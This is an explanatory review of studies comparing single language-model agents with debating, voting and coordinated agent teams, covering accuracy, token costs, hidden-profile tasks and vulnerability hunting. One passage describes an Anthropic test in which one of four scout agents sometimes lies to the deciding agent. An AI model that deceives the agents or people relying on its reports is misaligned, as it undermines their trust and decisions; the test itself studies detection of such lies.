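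Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debate 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. The debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among sixteen answers scored about 58% and used 14,000. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, but the debating agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. When the agents instead read messages about unrelated questions, they scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages may have made little difference.

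### Tasks that several agents can divide

In these tests every agent could see the whole question. Some tasks are too large for that, or have parts that agents can work on at the same time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six such tasks, for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The journal version is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

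One study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents worked separately and an aggregator combined their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned the work and reviewed the results. In a decentralised team, agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had a coordinator and allowed some direct messages between agents. The single agent and each team had the same total number of steps.

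| Task | One agent | Best team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | 63.1% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 62.1% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 50.6% |
| Working at a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 28.2% |

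Financial analysis gained most because agents can split the work, with one reading the news, another reading company filings and a third studying operations. Crafting an object can't be split up this way. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used up its budget on messages. The software and command-line results come from only twenty tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

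The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams, 5.1-fold in hybrid ones and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7%, and independent agents on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate.

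The independent agents are also a poor proxy for voting, because the aggregator neither compared their answers nor took a majority. Review did seem to catch some kinds of mistake, as agents left out an earlier fact in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams and 24.1% among independent agents. More complicated teams introduced other errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

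A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The paper also reports 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team. These figures can't be literally correct, because at 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt a single agent would achieve about 0.1 successes per thousand tokens. At best, their ratio suggests that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens per success as the single agent.

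Kim, Gu and colleagues concluded from these results that, as a rule of thumb, using several agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. The rule was right about whether several agents helped or hurt in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, but the statistical relationship behind it is weaker when the analysis accounts for having only six kinds of task.

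### A follow-up with customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The multi-agent team had a coordinator who spoke to the customer, an agent who used the database and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi wrote down their plan in advance, ran about 7,950 conversations with six models and limited the number of tokens each system could write.

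The choice of which tokens to limit mattered a lot, because a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. A limit on all tokens would mostly have penalised the team for giving each member the same instructions. Even without that penalty, the team succeeded 28 percentage points less often than the single agent on average. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. With the token limit removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

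Poor design probably explains part of this result. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not run it on the full set of conversations. Their test is strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against centralised teams in general. Changing the simulated customer also turned the tied result into a 10-point lead for the team.

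Coding agents have similar trouble sharing work. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

Large teams can still be worthwhile when meeting a deadline matters more than saving tokens. In *Agensh* (2026), agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to complete each of five large programming tasks. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, eight passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. The study held time constant but not tokens, so it doesn't show whether 128 agents were an efficient use of money.

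### Agents that review one another's findings

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents looked for security vulnerabilities in fifteen open-source projects. In the coordinated version, 45 agents with the same instructions each had a virtual machine and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each submission was valid and new. In the simpler version, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

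With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens compared with 3.2, so coordination looks three times as efficient.

The independent agents, however, had to stay in each project's core directories, while the coordinated agents could look wherever they expected to find vulnerabilities. About half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside the core directories. When Anthropic counted only those inside, the two methods seemed to use about as many tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so running both methods would have found 275.

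The experiment also can't show how much the reviews helped, because the coordinated agents differed from the independent ones in other ways. They had a forum, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of fault. A better test would give both groups the same code and arbiter, and let only one group review findings before submitting them. It would count false reports as well as real vulnerabilities, because saving the arbiter's time is one of the main reasons for reviewing.

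Finding vulnerabilities suits a team because a missed fault in one file doesn't damage the work on another. Anthropic also asked teams to spend twelve hours building a computer game whose parts depended on one another. The games were consistently bad. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, those using older models merged a smaller share of their work into the shared program. With most of the newer models, agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files.

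### Putting scattered information together

Communication should help most when each agent knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile. All members of a group know the same few facts, which favour the wrong choice, but each also has private facts that favour the right choice when the group combines them.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as candidates for a job, and ran 400 discussions per model. The better option won a majority, meaning at least three votes, about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of other Claude models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents choosing at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, so for most models the discussion was no better than guessing.

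The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B failed a similar task in tests by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. Five agents chose among four candidates. Their debates scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and a vote of thirty agents who saw only their own facts scored 1.0%. The debating agents mostly failed to share what they knew, since all five disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of cases. One agent with all the facts scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate, so putting the evidence into one prompt is the better choice when it fits.

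If the evidence has to stay divided among agents, telling them to trust one another more is risky. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the lies. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will do better on hidden profiles and worse when the dissenter is lying. Requiring each agent to list its private facts and their sources before any discussion would address the hidden-profile problem without asking agents to trust one another more.

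### Evidence from systems in use

Developers have published little about how much these checks help in everyday use. Anthropic writes that in Project Glasswing it scans open-source software with the simpler approach, independent agents searching in parallel. This shows that a model developer finds the approach practical, but the description does not compare it with any other method.

Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system for the argument that much of the apparent advantage of several agents comes from extra computation, and Kim, Gu and colleagues cite it for a 15-fold increase in tokens. Gains from extra computation may be worth having, but they don't show that several agents make better use of the same amount of computation than one agent does. Yang and Shi note that positive results for multi-agent systems rarely come from comparisons at equal compute.

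A builder with a working system can get better evidence by running two designs on the same live cases and sending users only one of the answers. If the designs disagree on 8% of 10,000 cases, people need to grade only those 800 to find out which design is more accurate. Ideally, the graders don't know which design gave which answer. They should also grade a random sample of the matching answers to catch errors both designs make.

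Some benefits, such as fewer complaints or less rework, appear only after users act on an answer. Measuring them requires randomly assigning each case to one of the two designs. This takes far more data, because the builder can no longer compare two answers to the same case. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 5% to 4% requires about 6,700 cases in each group.
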